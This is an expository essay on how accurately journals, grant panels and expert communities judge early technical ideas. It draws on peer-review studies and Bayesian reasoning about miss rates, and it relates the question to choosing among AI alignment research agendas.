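# How well expert communities judge early technical ideas that later prove transformative

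## What it means for a community to judge an early idea

Researchers, editors and funders judge technical ideas long before anyone knows whether the ideas will work, and they sometimes reject ones that later succeed and back ones that fail. In 1991 the Hypertext conference in San Antonio, a meeting for specialists in linked electronic documents, turned down a paper on the World Wide Web by Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau of the physics laboratory CERN. The two men instead showed the Web to passing delegates on a computer they set up at the venue. Noyes (2013), on CERN's own website, writes that the hypertext community was unimpressed because the Web looked rather simple.

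Nine years earlier the Japanese government had launched its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would think, talk and respond to spoken commands. The Los Angeles Times, in *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989), recalled the fanfare and compared the plan to the American effort to land a man on the moon. American companies founded a research consortium in response, and Gaines wrote in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that Western research "quickly reoriented" to match the Japanese programme. By 1992 Japan had spent about $400 million, had missed many of the project's goals, and was offering the software free to anyone, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

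The Web and the Fifth Generation were both early proposals, meaning technical ideas presented to experts before anyone has demonstrated their main promise. We can't learn from these two cases how often experts misjudge such ideas, or whether they tend to be too optimistic or too skeptical. To find out, we first have to decide who the experts are and what counts as an error.

### Who judges, and how a judgement shows itself

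What people later call a scientific community's verdict on an idea is a collection of smaller decisions by journal editors, reviewers, grant panels, conference audiences, employers, and a few leading figures whose opinions spread by word of mouth. Editors and reviewers write rejection letters, grant panels fund the work or decline to, and conference audiences may show no interest or include people who start working on the idea themselves.

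Berners-Lee faced several of these judges in quick succession. CERN approved neither of his two proposals for what became the Web, according to the Computer History Museum's *Inventing the Web*. When he and Cailliau urged colleagues in CERN's computing division to try the system, those colleagues "didn't seem to see how it would be useful", as Berners-Lee wrote in his memoir, quoted in MacManus's *1991*. The refusal in San Antonio followed. Yet by the end of that year about a dozen institutions, many of them physics laboratories, were publishing information on the Web. The judgment therefore depended on the community. The hypertext specialists saw a crude version of something they already had, while some physicists saw a way to share documents.

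Peer review is the most formal kind of judgement. An editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, usually anonymous to the author, who report on its merits and faults, and the editor then decides whether to publish it. An editor can also reject a manuscript without review, which is called desk rejection. Grant agencies judge proposals in much the same way.

Peer review is younger than most scientists suppose. Physics Today's *In referees we trust?* (2017) traces it to 1831, when the polymath William Whewell suggested that the Royal Society commission written reports on papers. The Society soon came to value the reports mainly for keeping embarrassing papers out of print. Physical Review, a leading American physics journal, did not officially require refereeing for every paper until the 1960s. An old rejection may therefore reflect only one editor's opinion. Acceptance has never certified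 that a paper is right. The biologist Michael Eisen says it means that a few people read the paper and "didn't see any major problems".

### Dismissal, neglect and overenthusiasm

Dismissal means that experts consider an idea and judge it wrong, unworkable or unimportant. "Unimportant" includes ideas that seem to add little to earlier work. Theodore Maiman got the first laser to work in May 1960, and Bloembergen (1993) recalls in *Physical Review Records the Birth of the Laser Era* that Physical Review Letters rejected the report. According to Brown, the editor explained that the note looked like an extension of another paper by Maiman. The editor was questioning the report's novelty, not whether the laser worked.

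Neglect means that experts pay an idea little or no attention, without judging it. Experts first dismissed and then neglected the work behind the mRNA vaccines. Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a cell's instructions for making a protein, and Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found that chemically modifying synthetic RNA reduces the immune reaction it otherwise triggers. Three journals rejected their paper, one of them calling it "an incremental advancement", according to *Tributaries of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*. Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel* reports that Nature refused it without review. After the journal Immunity published the paper in 2005, Weissman expected a rush of interest, but "the phone didn't ring for three or four years", he told the Association of American Medical Colleges. For a long time other researchers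 cited the paper only a few times a year, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

All four accounts date from after Karikó and Weissman won the Nobel Prize, and stories about prizewinners tend to emphasize early hardship. Anyone can check the citations, but the editors' reasoning is much harder to recover. Still, dismissal and neglect put an author in different positions, because only dismissal gives the author an objection to answer.

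Experts are overenthusiastic when they expect more from an idea than it delivers, or expect it sooner, even if the idea delivers something. When the Fifth Generation team showed its work to American scientists in 1989, its largest machine had 64 processors working in parallel, against the 1,000 that the planners had first announced, and the project leaders admitted that they had not made the advances in artificial intelligence they once anticipated. The American computer scientists who hosted the event were still impressed, the Los Angeles Times reported. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, counted the project a success and singled out the planning exercise that had brought Japan's leading experts together. Even if these favorable judgments are right, people in 1982 could still have expected far too much.

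A single idea can meet all three receptions. In 1975 César Milstein and Georges Köhler, in Cambridge, England, published a method for making monoclonal antibodies, identical copies of one of the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise invaders. Few people grasped its significance at the time, Marks writes in *Overlooked scientific innovation reaps rewards 40 years on*, and Nature's editors shortened the article. The British agency that handled patents for publicly funded research considered the method but declined it because it could not "identify any immediate practical applications". The agency was dismissing the method's commercial prospects, not the science. Its decision was also less foolish than it later looked, because soon after Nature accepted the paper, Köhler and Milstein found that they could not reproduce their own results, a problem that lasted six months.

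Opinion on monoclonal antibodies then swung so much that whether experts "got it right" depends almost entirely on the year one picks. Between 1981 and 1986, entrepreneurs launched many companies that promised antibodies as "magic bullets" against cancer, according to *Development of therapeutic antibodies for the treatment of diseases*. Halim writes in *Monoclonal Antibodies* that researchers' enthusiasm soared, fell after a long series of obstacles, and recovered only when American regulators approved two cancer antibodies in 1997 and 1998. Regulators around the world have now approved almost 200 antibody drugs, according to *Monoclonal Antibodies: Historical Perspective and Current Trends*.

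### Four possible outcomes

We can classify any early proposal by whether experts welcomed it and whether it proved transformative, meaning that it later changed what a field or an industry does.

| | Proved transformative | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts welcomed it** | RNA interference | Japan's Fifth Generation project |
| **Experts dismissed or neglected it** | The Web at Hypertext '91 | Einstein and Rosen's case against gravitational waves |

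RNA interference is a natural process by which cells silence particular genes. Biologists discovered it in 1998 and soon adopted it as a laboratory tool. Staudt, Yu and colleagues (2018) cite it as a transformative technical discovery in *High-impact and transformative science (HITS) metrics*. A community can also judge well by rejecting an idea that turns out to be wrong, though people seldom tell stories about such cases. In 1936 Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen sent Physical Review a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. The editor sent it to a referee, who criticised it. Einstein, surprised and offended that a stranger had read the manuscript, called the comments erroneous and took the paper elsewhere. The referee was right, and physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015.

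Most proposals that experts reject probably belong in the same category as Einstein's. Almost nobody writes the history of these proposals, and without some count of them we cannot tell how reliable a rejection is.

The table simplifies the cases by leaving out timing, so an idea that experts oversold for twenty years before it worked is in the same cell as one they welcomed with enthusiasm proportionate to its promise.

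### How anyone knows that an idea was transformative

The columns of the table are harder to fill in than the rows, because nobody can observe transformation when an idea arrives. The US National Science Foundation describes transformative work as ideas, discoveries or tools that radically change the understanding of an important concept or create a new field. That is a fair description, but it doesn't give a way to count such work. Staudt and colleagues note that no standard measure exists, even in hindsight, so anyone who wants numbers has to use a proxy.

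Citation counts are the usual measure of how a community judges an idea. A paper's citation count is the number of later papers that list it among their sources. The count is easy to collect and to compare across thousands of papers. But it measures attention, because scientists cite handy methods, useful surveys and mistakes they wish to correct as well as papers that overturn a field.

Staudt and colleagues tried to measure how transformative work is separately from how much it is cited. They sorted 10.8 million biomedical articles from 1983 to 2012 by field and five-year period, and scored each group on measures such as how many heavily used new terms it introduced and how old the work it cited was. They then combined the scores into one measure of transformativeness, which had a correlation of 0.40 with ordinary citation impact, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together.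 So heavily cited work is more likely than other work to be transformative, with plenty of exceptions. They also found that transformative work came into use sooner than other work, which is evidence against the idea that such work is typically ignored at first. I would not rely heavily on that finding, because their measures depend on what scientists cited and wrote during those thirty years and would hardly register an idea that everyone was still ignoring. For the same reason, they warn that some of the work they identified as transformative may prove to be a passing fad.

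Prizes are a stricter stand-in than citations, but they are few, many fields have no major ones, and they come late. Köhler and Milstein waited nine years for their Nobel, and Karikó and Weissman waited eighteen. Like citations, prizes are also expert opinion, so a study that checks early reviews against either one compares what experts thought at first with what they thought later. That comparison is reasonable, but it cannot reveal an error that the community never corrected.

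Adoption, meaning use by people other than the experts, escapes this circularity, but it depends on prices, patents and what competitors are selling. The New York Times report on the Fifth Generation said that its technical path had seemed a wise choice in 1982 but that the computer industry had moved elsewhere by 1992. Market conditions like these can keep a sound idea from spreading, and a mediocre idea can spread because it is free.

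### Judging an idea true and judging it worth pursuing

So far "welcome" has covered two different attitudes. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, traces the distinction to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who in 1977 separated accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. A scientist can pursue a theory without believing it. Fischer's example is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's proposal that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Much of the research at the time favoured the rival explanation, excess acid, so doctors had good reason not to accept the bacterial theory, but it was still well worth investigating. A specialist could consistently have doubted the theory and thought that somebody should test it.

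If experts demand proof before they support work on an idea, no new idea can qualify, because only that work could supply the proof. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend called this putting the cart before the horse. Experts can also support work on an idea without being obliged to join it. As Fischer points out, a person can think a line of research is valuable for the field but lack the training to contribute, so a shortage of recruits is weak evidence that experts have a low opinion of the idea.

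In 1995, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health reviewed gene therapy, the treatment of disease by transferring genes into patients' cells, and judged its results so far separately from its long-term potential. By then 597 people had undergone gene transfer, and the institutes were spending about $200 million a year on the field. The panel's chairs, Orkin and Motulsky (1995), wrote in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* that no trial had definitively shown a clinical benefit and that researchers and their sponsors had oversold their results. They also credited gene therapy with "extraordinary potential" in the long term and called for more basic research on how to deliver genes into cells. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, according to *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*.

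The panel endorsed pursuit of the idea but not reliance on it, which means acting as if it is right. I think that was correct on the evidence available in 1995, and it would have been correct even if gene therapy had never worked. We need to know which question experts were answering before we call their answer a mistake. In the early 1980s, a doctor could reasonably keep treating ulcers as an acid problem, but a grant panel would have had much more trouble justifying a refusal to fund a cheap test of the bacterial theory.

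### Why alignment researchers ask about this record

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Some researchers study the internal computations of neural networks, hoping to learn what a system is doing. Others train systems on human judgements of their behaviour, use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems, or develop mathematical theories of goal-directed behaviour. These research programmes, or agendas, compete for the same limited supply of people, money and computing power.

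The agendas are also early proposals, because each is meant to produce methods that will still work on systems more capable than any that exist, and nobody can test that today. Funders and new researchers therefore rely on experienced people's opinions of each agenda, so it is natural to ask how accurate such opinions have been in other fields. Someone whose agenda is out of favour can cite Karikó, and someone who distrusts the fashionable agenda can cite the Fifth Generation, but each example comes from only one cell of the table.

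The errors may also do more harm than they did in San Antonio, where Berners-Lee could still give his software away after his paper was rejected. If the few funders of alignment research dismiss a sound agenda, it may get no serious trial before developers need its results. If developers rely on an agenda that experts have overrated, they may release a system whose safety depends on a method that fails.

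## How to count misjudgements, and what lists of famous rejections leave out

Katalin Karikó's story is good evidence that experts sometimes turn down important ideas, but no evidence that the ideas they turn down are usually important. People who collect such stories often treat the two claims as one. *Science advances one funeral at a time*, a post on a forum popular with AI alignment researchers, centres on eight famous cases, including those of Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues ridiculed his advice that doctors wash their hands, and Dan Shechtman, whose discovery of a new kind of crystal was mocked by the double Nobel laureate Linus Pauling. The post concludes that the alignment innovations that matter most in hindsight will come from people whose ideas at first sounded ridiculous, and it invites readers with a "crazy hunch" to get in touch.

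Their prediction could be right even if ridiculous-sounding ideas are very poor bets, because the two claims are about shares of different groups.

### The miss rate and the two yields

The miss rate is the share of transformative ideas that experts first dismissed or neglected. The yield of dismissed ideas is the share of those ideas that prove transformative, and the yield of welcomed ideas is the same share among welcomed ones. Let T mean "the idea proves transformative", D "experts dismiss or neglect it" and W "experts welcome it". The miss rate is then the conditional probability P(D | T), the probability of D given T, and the yields are P(T | D) and P(T | W). For simplicity, every idea counts as either D or W.

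P(D | T) and P(T | D) look alike, and they can differ by a factor of a thousand. Bayes' rule, the theorem for turning a conditional probability around, connects them. It needs two more quantities: the base rate b, which is the share of all proposals that prove transformative, and the share d of the *other* proposals that experts dismiss. With m for the miss rate:

yield of dismissed ideas = (m × b) / (m × b + d × (1 − b))

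yield of welcomed ideas = ((1 − m) × b) / ((1 − m) × b + (1 − d) × (1 − b))

The numerator of each fraction is the share of all proposals that both got a given verdict and proved transformative. The denominator is the share of all proposals that got that verdict.

In an invented example, experts judge 10,010 proposals, of which 10 will prove transformative. They dismiss 6 of those 10 and 95% of the other 10,000.

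| | Transformative | Not transformative | Total | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dismissed** | 6 | 9,500 | 9,506 | 0.06% |
| **Welcomed** | 4 | 500 | 504 | 0.8% |

An idea these experts welcomed is about 12.6 times as likely to be transformative as one they dismissed. About one in 126 welcomed ideas is transformative, compared with one in nearly 1,600 dismissed ideas. A list of either kind of error would still make the experts look bad, because they dismissed six of the ten transformative ideas, and 500 of the 504 ideas they welcomed came to nothing.

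After a journal had turned down one of his most cited papers, the physicist Eugene Wigner remarked that "not all articles originally rejected by a journal prove to be valueless". A list of rejected breakthroughs can establish only that some dismissed ideas prove valuable, not what proportion do.

### When the experts' advantage disappears

The comparison comes out most simply in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Dividing the odds for a welcomed idea by the odds for a dismissed one gives

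((1 − m) / m) × (d / (1 − d))

which is 12.7 in the example. The base rate has cancelled out. The expression is greater than 1 whenever d is greater than m, so welcomed ideas are the better bet as long as experts dismiss a larger share of the duds than of the breakthroughs. A miss rate of 60% sounds damning only until one learns that the same experts dismissed 95% of everything else.

Changing the invented numbers shows how much room that leaves. Each row keeps the 10 transformative proposals and the 10,000 others.

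| Transformative ideas dismissed | Other ideas dismissed | Yield of dismissed ideas | Yield of welcomed ideas | Welcomed yield divided by dismissed yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 95% | 0.06% | 0.80% | 12.6 |
| 9 of 10 | 95% | 0.09% | 0.20% | 2.1 |
| 6 of 10 | 80% | 0.07% | 0.20% | 2.7 |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| 6 of 10 | 50% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.67 |

Even when experts dismiss nine in ten breakthroughs, the ideas they welcome can be twice as likely to be breakthroughs as the ideas they dismiss. If they dismiss 60% of breakthroughs and 60% of other ideas, their verdicts carry no information. In the bottom row, they dismiss a larger share of breakthroughs than of other ideas, so an investor would do better choosing from the ideas they reject.

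Some critics of peer review believe something like the bottom row is true. *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) cites one who suspected that journals almost exist to sift out and reject the really original work. That critic may be right, but the claim is about how m compares with d, and a collection of rejected breakthroughs gives no information about d.

The base rate affects whether the dismissed pile is worth searching, though not which pile is better. Suppose that 1,000 of 11,000 proposals were transformative and the experts behaved as in the first row. Then 5.9% of the dismissed ideas and 44% of the welcomed ones would be transformative. At that base rate, the dismissed pile might be well worth searching. If only one proposal in a thousand were transformative, searching it would almost certainly not be worthwhile, unless the searcher had another way to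 tell the dismissed ideas apart.

That proviso is the best argument for contrarian funding. The blog Nintil, which has a long collection of rejected breakthroughs, also makes the argument carefully. It says that no funder can filter perfectly, but anyone able to rate proposals better than the reviewers, or just differently, could find some of the good ones they missed. In the example, a second reader could match the welcomed pile's rate of breakthroughs, 4 in 504, by picking three of the six dismissed breakthroughs and only 375 of the 9,500 duds, which makes 3 in 378. That means rejecting 96% of the bad ideas that experts have already rejected, while keeping half of the good ones. Favouring an idea *because* experts dismissed it does not separate the good ideas from the bad.

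### Counting the laureates

Scholars have been collecting cases of resistance for decades. An early landmark is *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery*, which the Columbia sociologist Bernard Barber published in Science in 1961. In the subtitle, as *Obstructions to new ideas* gives it, Barber complained that resistance by scientists had yet to receive the scrutiny given to religious and ideological sources of resistance. According to Campanario, Barber also pointed out that such episodes clash with open-mindedness, one of the strongest values in science. Cases are a sensible way to study where resistance comes from, since one well-documented case is enough to show that a source exists. But no number of cases can give a miss rate unless somebody also counts the discoveries that met no resistance.

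Campanario came closer than most to counting such misjudgements. He searched autobiographies, Nobel lectures, interviews and similar documents by Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. He found 24 who met resistance from journal editors or referees over work that later earned the prize, and 19 who met it from the scientific community at large. No one is on both lists, so the total is 43.

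Campanario's 43 cases amount to about 8% of the 545 laureates covered by *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates* (193 in physics, 163 in chemistry and 189 in medicine). The dataset was compiled after his article, so 545 is only roughly the right denominator. He left out four more cases because he had no new material on them or no account by the laureate, and including them brings the share to nearly 9%. Each newly found case would raise the figure, so it is a lower bound on the share of laureates who met some resistance.

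Campanario's count sets no useful upper bound on how many laureates had a hard time. The other 500 or so may have had an easy time, a hard time they never wrote about, or one they wrote about somewhere he didn't look. He warns that his results do not generalise to all laureates, because he did not sample them systematically.

Even the lower bound is hard to interpret, because "rejection" covers several different things. When Hans Krebs sent Nature the first report of the citric acid cycle, the central pathway by which cells extract energy from food, the journal returned it without judging the science. It explained that it already had enough letters for seven or eight weeks, and offered to hold his until the backlog cleared. Arne Tiselius, who invented an improved way of separating proteins with an electric field, picked the wrong journal. A biochemical journal turned his paper down as too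 "physical", but once another journal printed it, the reaction was, in his words, "immediate and extremely positive". Frits Zernike's invention was dismissed in the full sense. When he showed his phase-contrast microscope to the Zeiss optical works in 1932, one of its oldest scientists told him that if it had any practical value, Zeiss would have invented it long ago.

Campanario's data cannot be used to calculate what share of dismissed ideas later proved transformative. That would require knowing, for example, what else Nature rejected in June 1937.

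### The same question with other prizes and other papers

Highly cited papers are a larger group to study than prize-winning work, and Campanario's two studies of them gave very different results. *Consolation for the Scientist* (1993) examined 316 short commentaries in which scientists looked back on their own highly cited papers, and found that 5.7% mentioned difficulty in doing or publishing the work. For *Rejecting highly cited papers* (2007), Campanario and Acedo asked 815 scientists directly whether they had met such difficulty with their highly cited articles. Of the 132 who replied, 85 (64%) reported trouble with referees, editors or other scientists.

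Part of the gap must arise because people report grievances when asked that they wouldn't volunteer. Part of it probably comes from who replied. The true share could be anywhere from 10% (85 in 815), if none of the 683 people who didn't reply had met any trouble, to 94%, if all of them had. The survey alone can't narrow that range, and "trouble" here covers everything from outright disbelief to a grumpy referee.

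The science writer Bernard Dixon's *Disbelief Greeted Classics In Top U.K. Medical Journals* covers the six most cited papers that The Lancet and the British Medical Journal (BMJ) published between 1955 and 1988. Four of the six recorded ideas that experts at first rejected or disbelieved. Because Dixon chose the papers by citations and not for their stories of rejection, the sample also includes two whose ideas met no disbelief, so one can compute a miss rate of four in six, or 67%.

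Six papers is a very small sample, though. If they were a random draw from some larger class of medical classics, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 22% to 96%. They were not drawn at random, and six is an unusual cutoff.

Dixon's first case is also less clear than the headline. In 1967 Marina Seabright, working at a hospital in Salisbury, saw strange stripes on a preparation of chromosomes, and senior specialists told her they were artefacts. She could not reproduce the stripes, even after adding instant coffee in case an accidental splash had caused them. Four years later she worked out that the cause was trypsin, an enzyme that had contaminated the sample. The specialists had therefore dismissed the stripes before she had a reproducible technique. They missed the importance of the stripes, so counting this as a misjudgement is defensible, but it is harsh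 to conclude that they reasoned badly.

Dixon also wrote about the fifty most cited BMJ papers of 1945 to 1989, in an article that Garfield (1990) reprinted in *In Honor of 150 Years*. He treats rejection as a side issue and mentions it for only a handful of the papers. For instance, Alice Stewart's group at Oxford found the money for train fares for its survey of childhood cancers after the Medical Research Council refused to pay, and the resulting paper ranks third. As with Campanario's two figures, the rate of rejection seems to depend a great deal on whether the person counting was looking for it.

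Authors can also raise their own papers' citation counts. The neurologist Svend Strandgaard, whose paper on blood flow in the brain is among the fifty, suggested that its count was partly due to his having "quoted the work incessantly" in his own reviews.

### What drops out of the record

Someone who starts from a prize or a famous technology and works backwards will collect only rejections that turned out to be mistakes. In the invented example, that person would find the six and none of the 9,500, and would calculate the yield of the dismissed pile as 100% instead of 0.06%. Nintil's author acknowledges this, writing that the ideas' eventual success "is why we know about these cases". Starting from the outcome also makes the original verdict look less reasonable than it was. The Journal of Chemical Physics twice rejected the paper by Richard Ernst that became the basis of modern nuclear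 magnetic resonance, a technique for studying molecules with radio waves, because it wasn't original enough. Ernst later confirmed that he and his co-author had not foreseen the revolution it would bring either.

Most of these stories also come from the people whose ideas won. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Extreme Bias* (2015) describes a survey of one journal's authors in which those whose papers had been accepted supported nearly everything about the journal, and opinions of the editors' competence depended largely on that single decision. Laureates probably have a similar bias. Barry Marshall, a laureate for the bacterial theory of ulcers, recalls that journals rejected most of his work and that colleagues disbelieved his results because they "simply could not be true". Goldacre's *Studies of studies show that we get things wrong* (2017), an outsider's account of the same history, reports only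 a decade between the first hint of a finding and international guidelines recommending antibiotics for every ulcer patient with the infection. The two accounts can both be accurate, because a decade is quick for medicine but long for a researcher waiting to be believed.

Lists of famous rejections leave out laureates who had nothing to complain of. When Campanario wrote to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg about his project, Lederberg (2004), in *resistance to scientific discovery*, replied that he had met reasonable skepticism but "nothing daunting", and could hardly complain of delay, having won a Nobel Prize at 33. He also thought the well-known story of Barbara McClintock and her "jumping genes" was more complicated than people make it. Nobody doubted her data, he wrote, but her brilliant interpretations came mixed with unproductive speculation. He considered resistance indispensable.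 It isn't obvious whether the lists overstate or understate the miss rate. A few exaggerated grievances would inflate it, but unreported rejections among the hundreds of laureates who never wrote about the subject could easily outweigh them.

Of the cases these lists leave out, good ideas that never recovered should most worry a defender of expert judgement. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity was neglected from 1865 until 1900, and Campanario mentions a chemist's article that the Journal of the American Chemical Society printed in 1957, 25 years after its author first submitted it. Both were nearly lost, so other ideas have probably been lost completely. Lederberg suspected that the worst effect of bad reviewing is that scientists learn to lower their ambitions, in which case some ideas never reached a referee. An idea that is never recovered has changed nothing, so strictly speaking it isn't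 transformative, but a funder who wants to know how much harm dismissal does will want to include it.

Suppose that, in the invented example, three of the 9,500 supposed duds would have been transformative if anyone had pursued them. The miss rate rises from 60% to 69%, but welcomed ideas are still more than eight times as likely to prove transformative as dismissed ones. For the two groups to be equally likely, about 75 dismissed ideas would have to be transformative, which means 69 lost breakthroughs on top of the six that recovered. Nobody can rule that out by looking, but it would mean that experts buried several times more great ideas than the ones we know about.

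Correct dismissals leave even less of a record, unless the author is famous, as Einstein was, or becomes so. Physical Review Letters rejected Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, an odd behaviour of electrons in strong magnetic fields, because a referee had found mistakes in it. Laughlin later won a Nobel Prize, and Campanario sensibly leaves this rejection out of his count.

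Wartime governments ask the public for inventions and keep records of them, which show some of the rejected ideas that lists of famous rejections leave out. In 1915 the US Navy set up a Naval Consulting Board under Thomas Edison. According to IEEE-USA, a professional body for engineers, the board received 110,000 suggestions, thought 110 worth developing, and saw one go into production. The Navy also gives a total of more than 110,000, but the National Park Service gives about 11,000. The Park Service identifies the one that went into production as the Ruggles Orientator, a simulated pilot's seat on gimbals. On either total, the board turned away at least 99% of what it received. During the Second World War a similar body, the National Inventors Council, examined 29,300 inventions, and Time's *Crackpot Holiday* describes a few of the rejects. One was a bomb full of skunk musk, meant to sicken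 an enemy crew so that Americans could board their ship and tow it home.

Members of the public are not specialists, so the suggestions they sent to the Navy surely contained a smaller share of good ideas than papers sent to a physics journal do. Nobody has checked whether the Navy rejected any good ones. Still, lists of famous rejections include none of the suggestions it rejected. A commenter on *Science advances one funeral at a time* made the same point from experience, writing that most of the exciting claims he had watched experts dismiss, such as neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, had been false.

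### A class fixed in advance

Choosing the set of ideas before anyone knows how they will turn out, and grading all of them later, would avoid most of these problems. The set could be every manuscript a journal received in a given year, or every application to one grant panel. The verdicts should come from documents written at the time, not from memory, and the people grading the outcomes should not know the verdicts. Campanario proposes searching the archives of journals that rejected laureates' papers, if the journals would open their confidential files. That would replace recollections with letters, but it would still select cases by who won the prize, so it would be better to examine all of a year's submissions.

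*Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (Physics Today, 2014) describes a study by Siler, Lee and Bero that followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, including the 946 that the journals rejected. Other researchers have graded old lists of technology forecasts item by item.

Transformative ideas are so rare that studying how experts judge them requires very large samples. If one proposal in a thousand is transformative, a study needs about 10,000 proposals to include ten on average. Even then, if experts dismissed six of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from 26% to 88%. Researchers therefore tend to lower the bar, for example to the most cited 1% or 2% of papers. This gives them enough successes to count, but the results describe how experts judge well-cited papers rather than transformative ideas.

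A harder problem is that the verdict helps to produce the outcome. Welcomed proposals get money, staff and readers that most dismissed ones don't, and some dismissed proposals fail for lack of them. A measured advantage of 12.6 to 1 would therefore be partly foresight and partly the effect of the support. A funder could separate the two by funding a random sample of the proposals its panel rejected and comparing their results with those of the proposals the panel liked. At a base rate of one in a thousand, it would have to fund a great many rejected proposals for the comparison to be informative.

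## Journals and conferences: review scores compared with later influence

Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the Annals of Internal Medicine, the BMJ and The Lancet in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62 of them. As a proxy for influence, the researchers counted the citations that each manuscript published in any journal had received about a decade later.

On average the journals chose well, in that the papers they accepted were later cited more than those they rejected. Papers rejected after peer review were also cited more than papers rejected without it, and higher referee scores went with more citations. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers among the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published, 12 of them without review, according to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014).

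### How surprising are fourteen misses?

Journals that accept very few papers will miss most of the best ones even if they choose by lot. Had these three drawn 62 of the 808 papers at random, the chance of missing all of the top 14 would have been

(746/808) × (745/807) × … × (733/795) ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. Statsguy's *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, a sharp critique of the study, puts the chance at about 40% by counting all 1,008 manuscripts. The smaller pool is the better one, because a manuscript that nobody printed had little chance of becoming one of the most cited.

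Nobody chose the cutoff of 14 in advance, either. Clancy points out in *What does peer review know?* that the journals accepted the 15th most cited paper. They therefore rejected 14 of the top 15, or 93%, compared with 92% of the other published papers. As the previous section showed, when the two rates are equal, a journal's decision gives no information about which papers will become the most cited.

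Fourteen papers are too few to prove that the journals had no skill at all. If the top papers had been twice as likely as average to be accepted, the journals would still have rejected all 14 about one time in ten. At three times the average chance, they would have done so about one time in forty. The study is therefore decent evidence that these journals were not good at spotting papers that would later be among the most cited. It is not evidence that they were biased against unconventional work, although many people read it that way.

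The 12 desk rejections are also less striking than they look. Editors made 722 of the 946 rejections without consulting referees, so on average about 11 of every 14 rejected papers were desk rejections. A desk rejection is usually one editor's quick decision, often based on the title, the abstract and a brief look at the rest. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* notes that the decision depends on soft criteria such as novelty, fit and likely interest, and that editors of the same journal agreed only modestly when they independently screened the same submissions.

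Some of these decisions weren't dismissals in the sense used here, because an editor can think a paper excellent and still reject it as unsuited to the journal's readers. In *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014), Bloom, writing as executive editor of the BMJ, says that judging whether authors did the work properly requires specialist referees, while editors routinely decide for themselves what will interest their readers. She says the BMJ's research editors look for likely effects on clinical practice and breadth of interest, not for citations.

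Rejection also did limited harm. Other peer-reviewed journals published all 14 papers, and none of the highly cited ones took more than 500 days to be published, according to Clancy.

Statsguy also suspects an error in the data, because even the least-cited group of papers averaged 69.8 citations, well above The Lancet's impact factor of 39.2. This objection fails because an impact factor covers citations received in a single year, while these papers' totals cover about a decade.

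### Thirty thousand economics papers

Testing whether referees can recognise the top 2% of papers requires far more than 14 such papers. For *What do Editors Maximize?* (2017), Card and DellaVigna obtained anonymised records of about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Economists usually circulate drafts before publication, so rejected papers can gather citations too, and the researchers could match every submission to its later citation count.

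Each paper that passed the editors' initial screening went to two to four referees, who chose one of seven recommendations from "Definitely Reject" to "Accept". Papers that every referee wanted revised and resubmitted later received many times more citations than papers that every referee wanted to reject outright. Clancy, citing a later version of the study, reports that referees' recommendations also helped predict which papers would be among the most cited 2%.

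Papers in famous journals may be cited more partly because publication there brings them more readers. To exclude this effect, Card and DellaVigna compared papers that were all eventually rejected. Those that editors had sent to referees gathered about 80% more citations than those rejected at the desk. Since the journal published neither group, the editors must have seen some merit in the papers they sent out. But when editors decided which refereed papers to invite back for revision, whatever they knew beyond the referees' recommendations correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with later citations.

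Judged by citations, the economics journals systematically underrated established authors. This was the only systematic error in the data, and it is the opposite of what the famous stories suggest. Among papers with similar referee ratings, those by authors with eight recent publications in major journals received two to three times as many citations as those by authors with none. Well-known authors might be cited more than their papers deserve, so Card and DellaVigna showed economists matched pairs of papers and asked how many citations each deserved relative to the other. The economists' answers lowered the prolific authors' relative count by only 2%. It seems that referees held established authors to a higher standard, and editors corrected for only a small part of this.

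### What happens to rejected papers elsewhere

Researchers without access to journals' files have asked authors where they sent their papers before publication. In *The Benefits of Rejection*, Williams describes a large survey of this kind that Vincent Calcagno and colleagues published in *Science* in 2012. They found that papers rejected by one journal and then accepted by another received more citations than other papers.

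Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, surveyed 10,580 ecology papers and compared each previously rejected paper with papers submitted first to the journal that eventually published it. Rejected papers that moved to a journal of similar standing gathered 16% fewer citations than those first submissions, and rejected papers that moved up gathered 22% fewer. Those that moved to a much lower-ranked journal gathered about 3% more.

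That last group suggests how both surveys could be right. A paper that a top journal narrowly rejects may well be better than what the modest journal that accepts it usually publishes, so its success there doesn't show that the top journal made a mistake. The referees' comments may also have improved the paper, as Paine and Fox acknowledge.

A more direct test compares the citations of rejected papers with those of papers in the journal that rejected them. Only 3.8% of the rejected papers were cited more than the journal's median paper, whereas half of its own papers are, by definition. This probably makes the editors' judgment look better than it was, because papers in prominent journals attract extra citations and rejected papers appear later.

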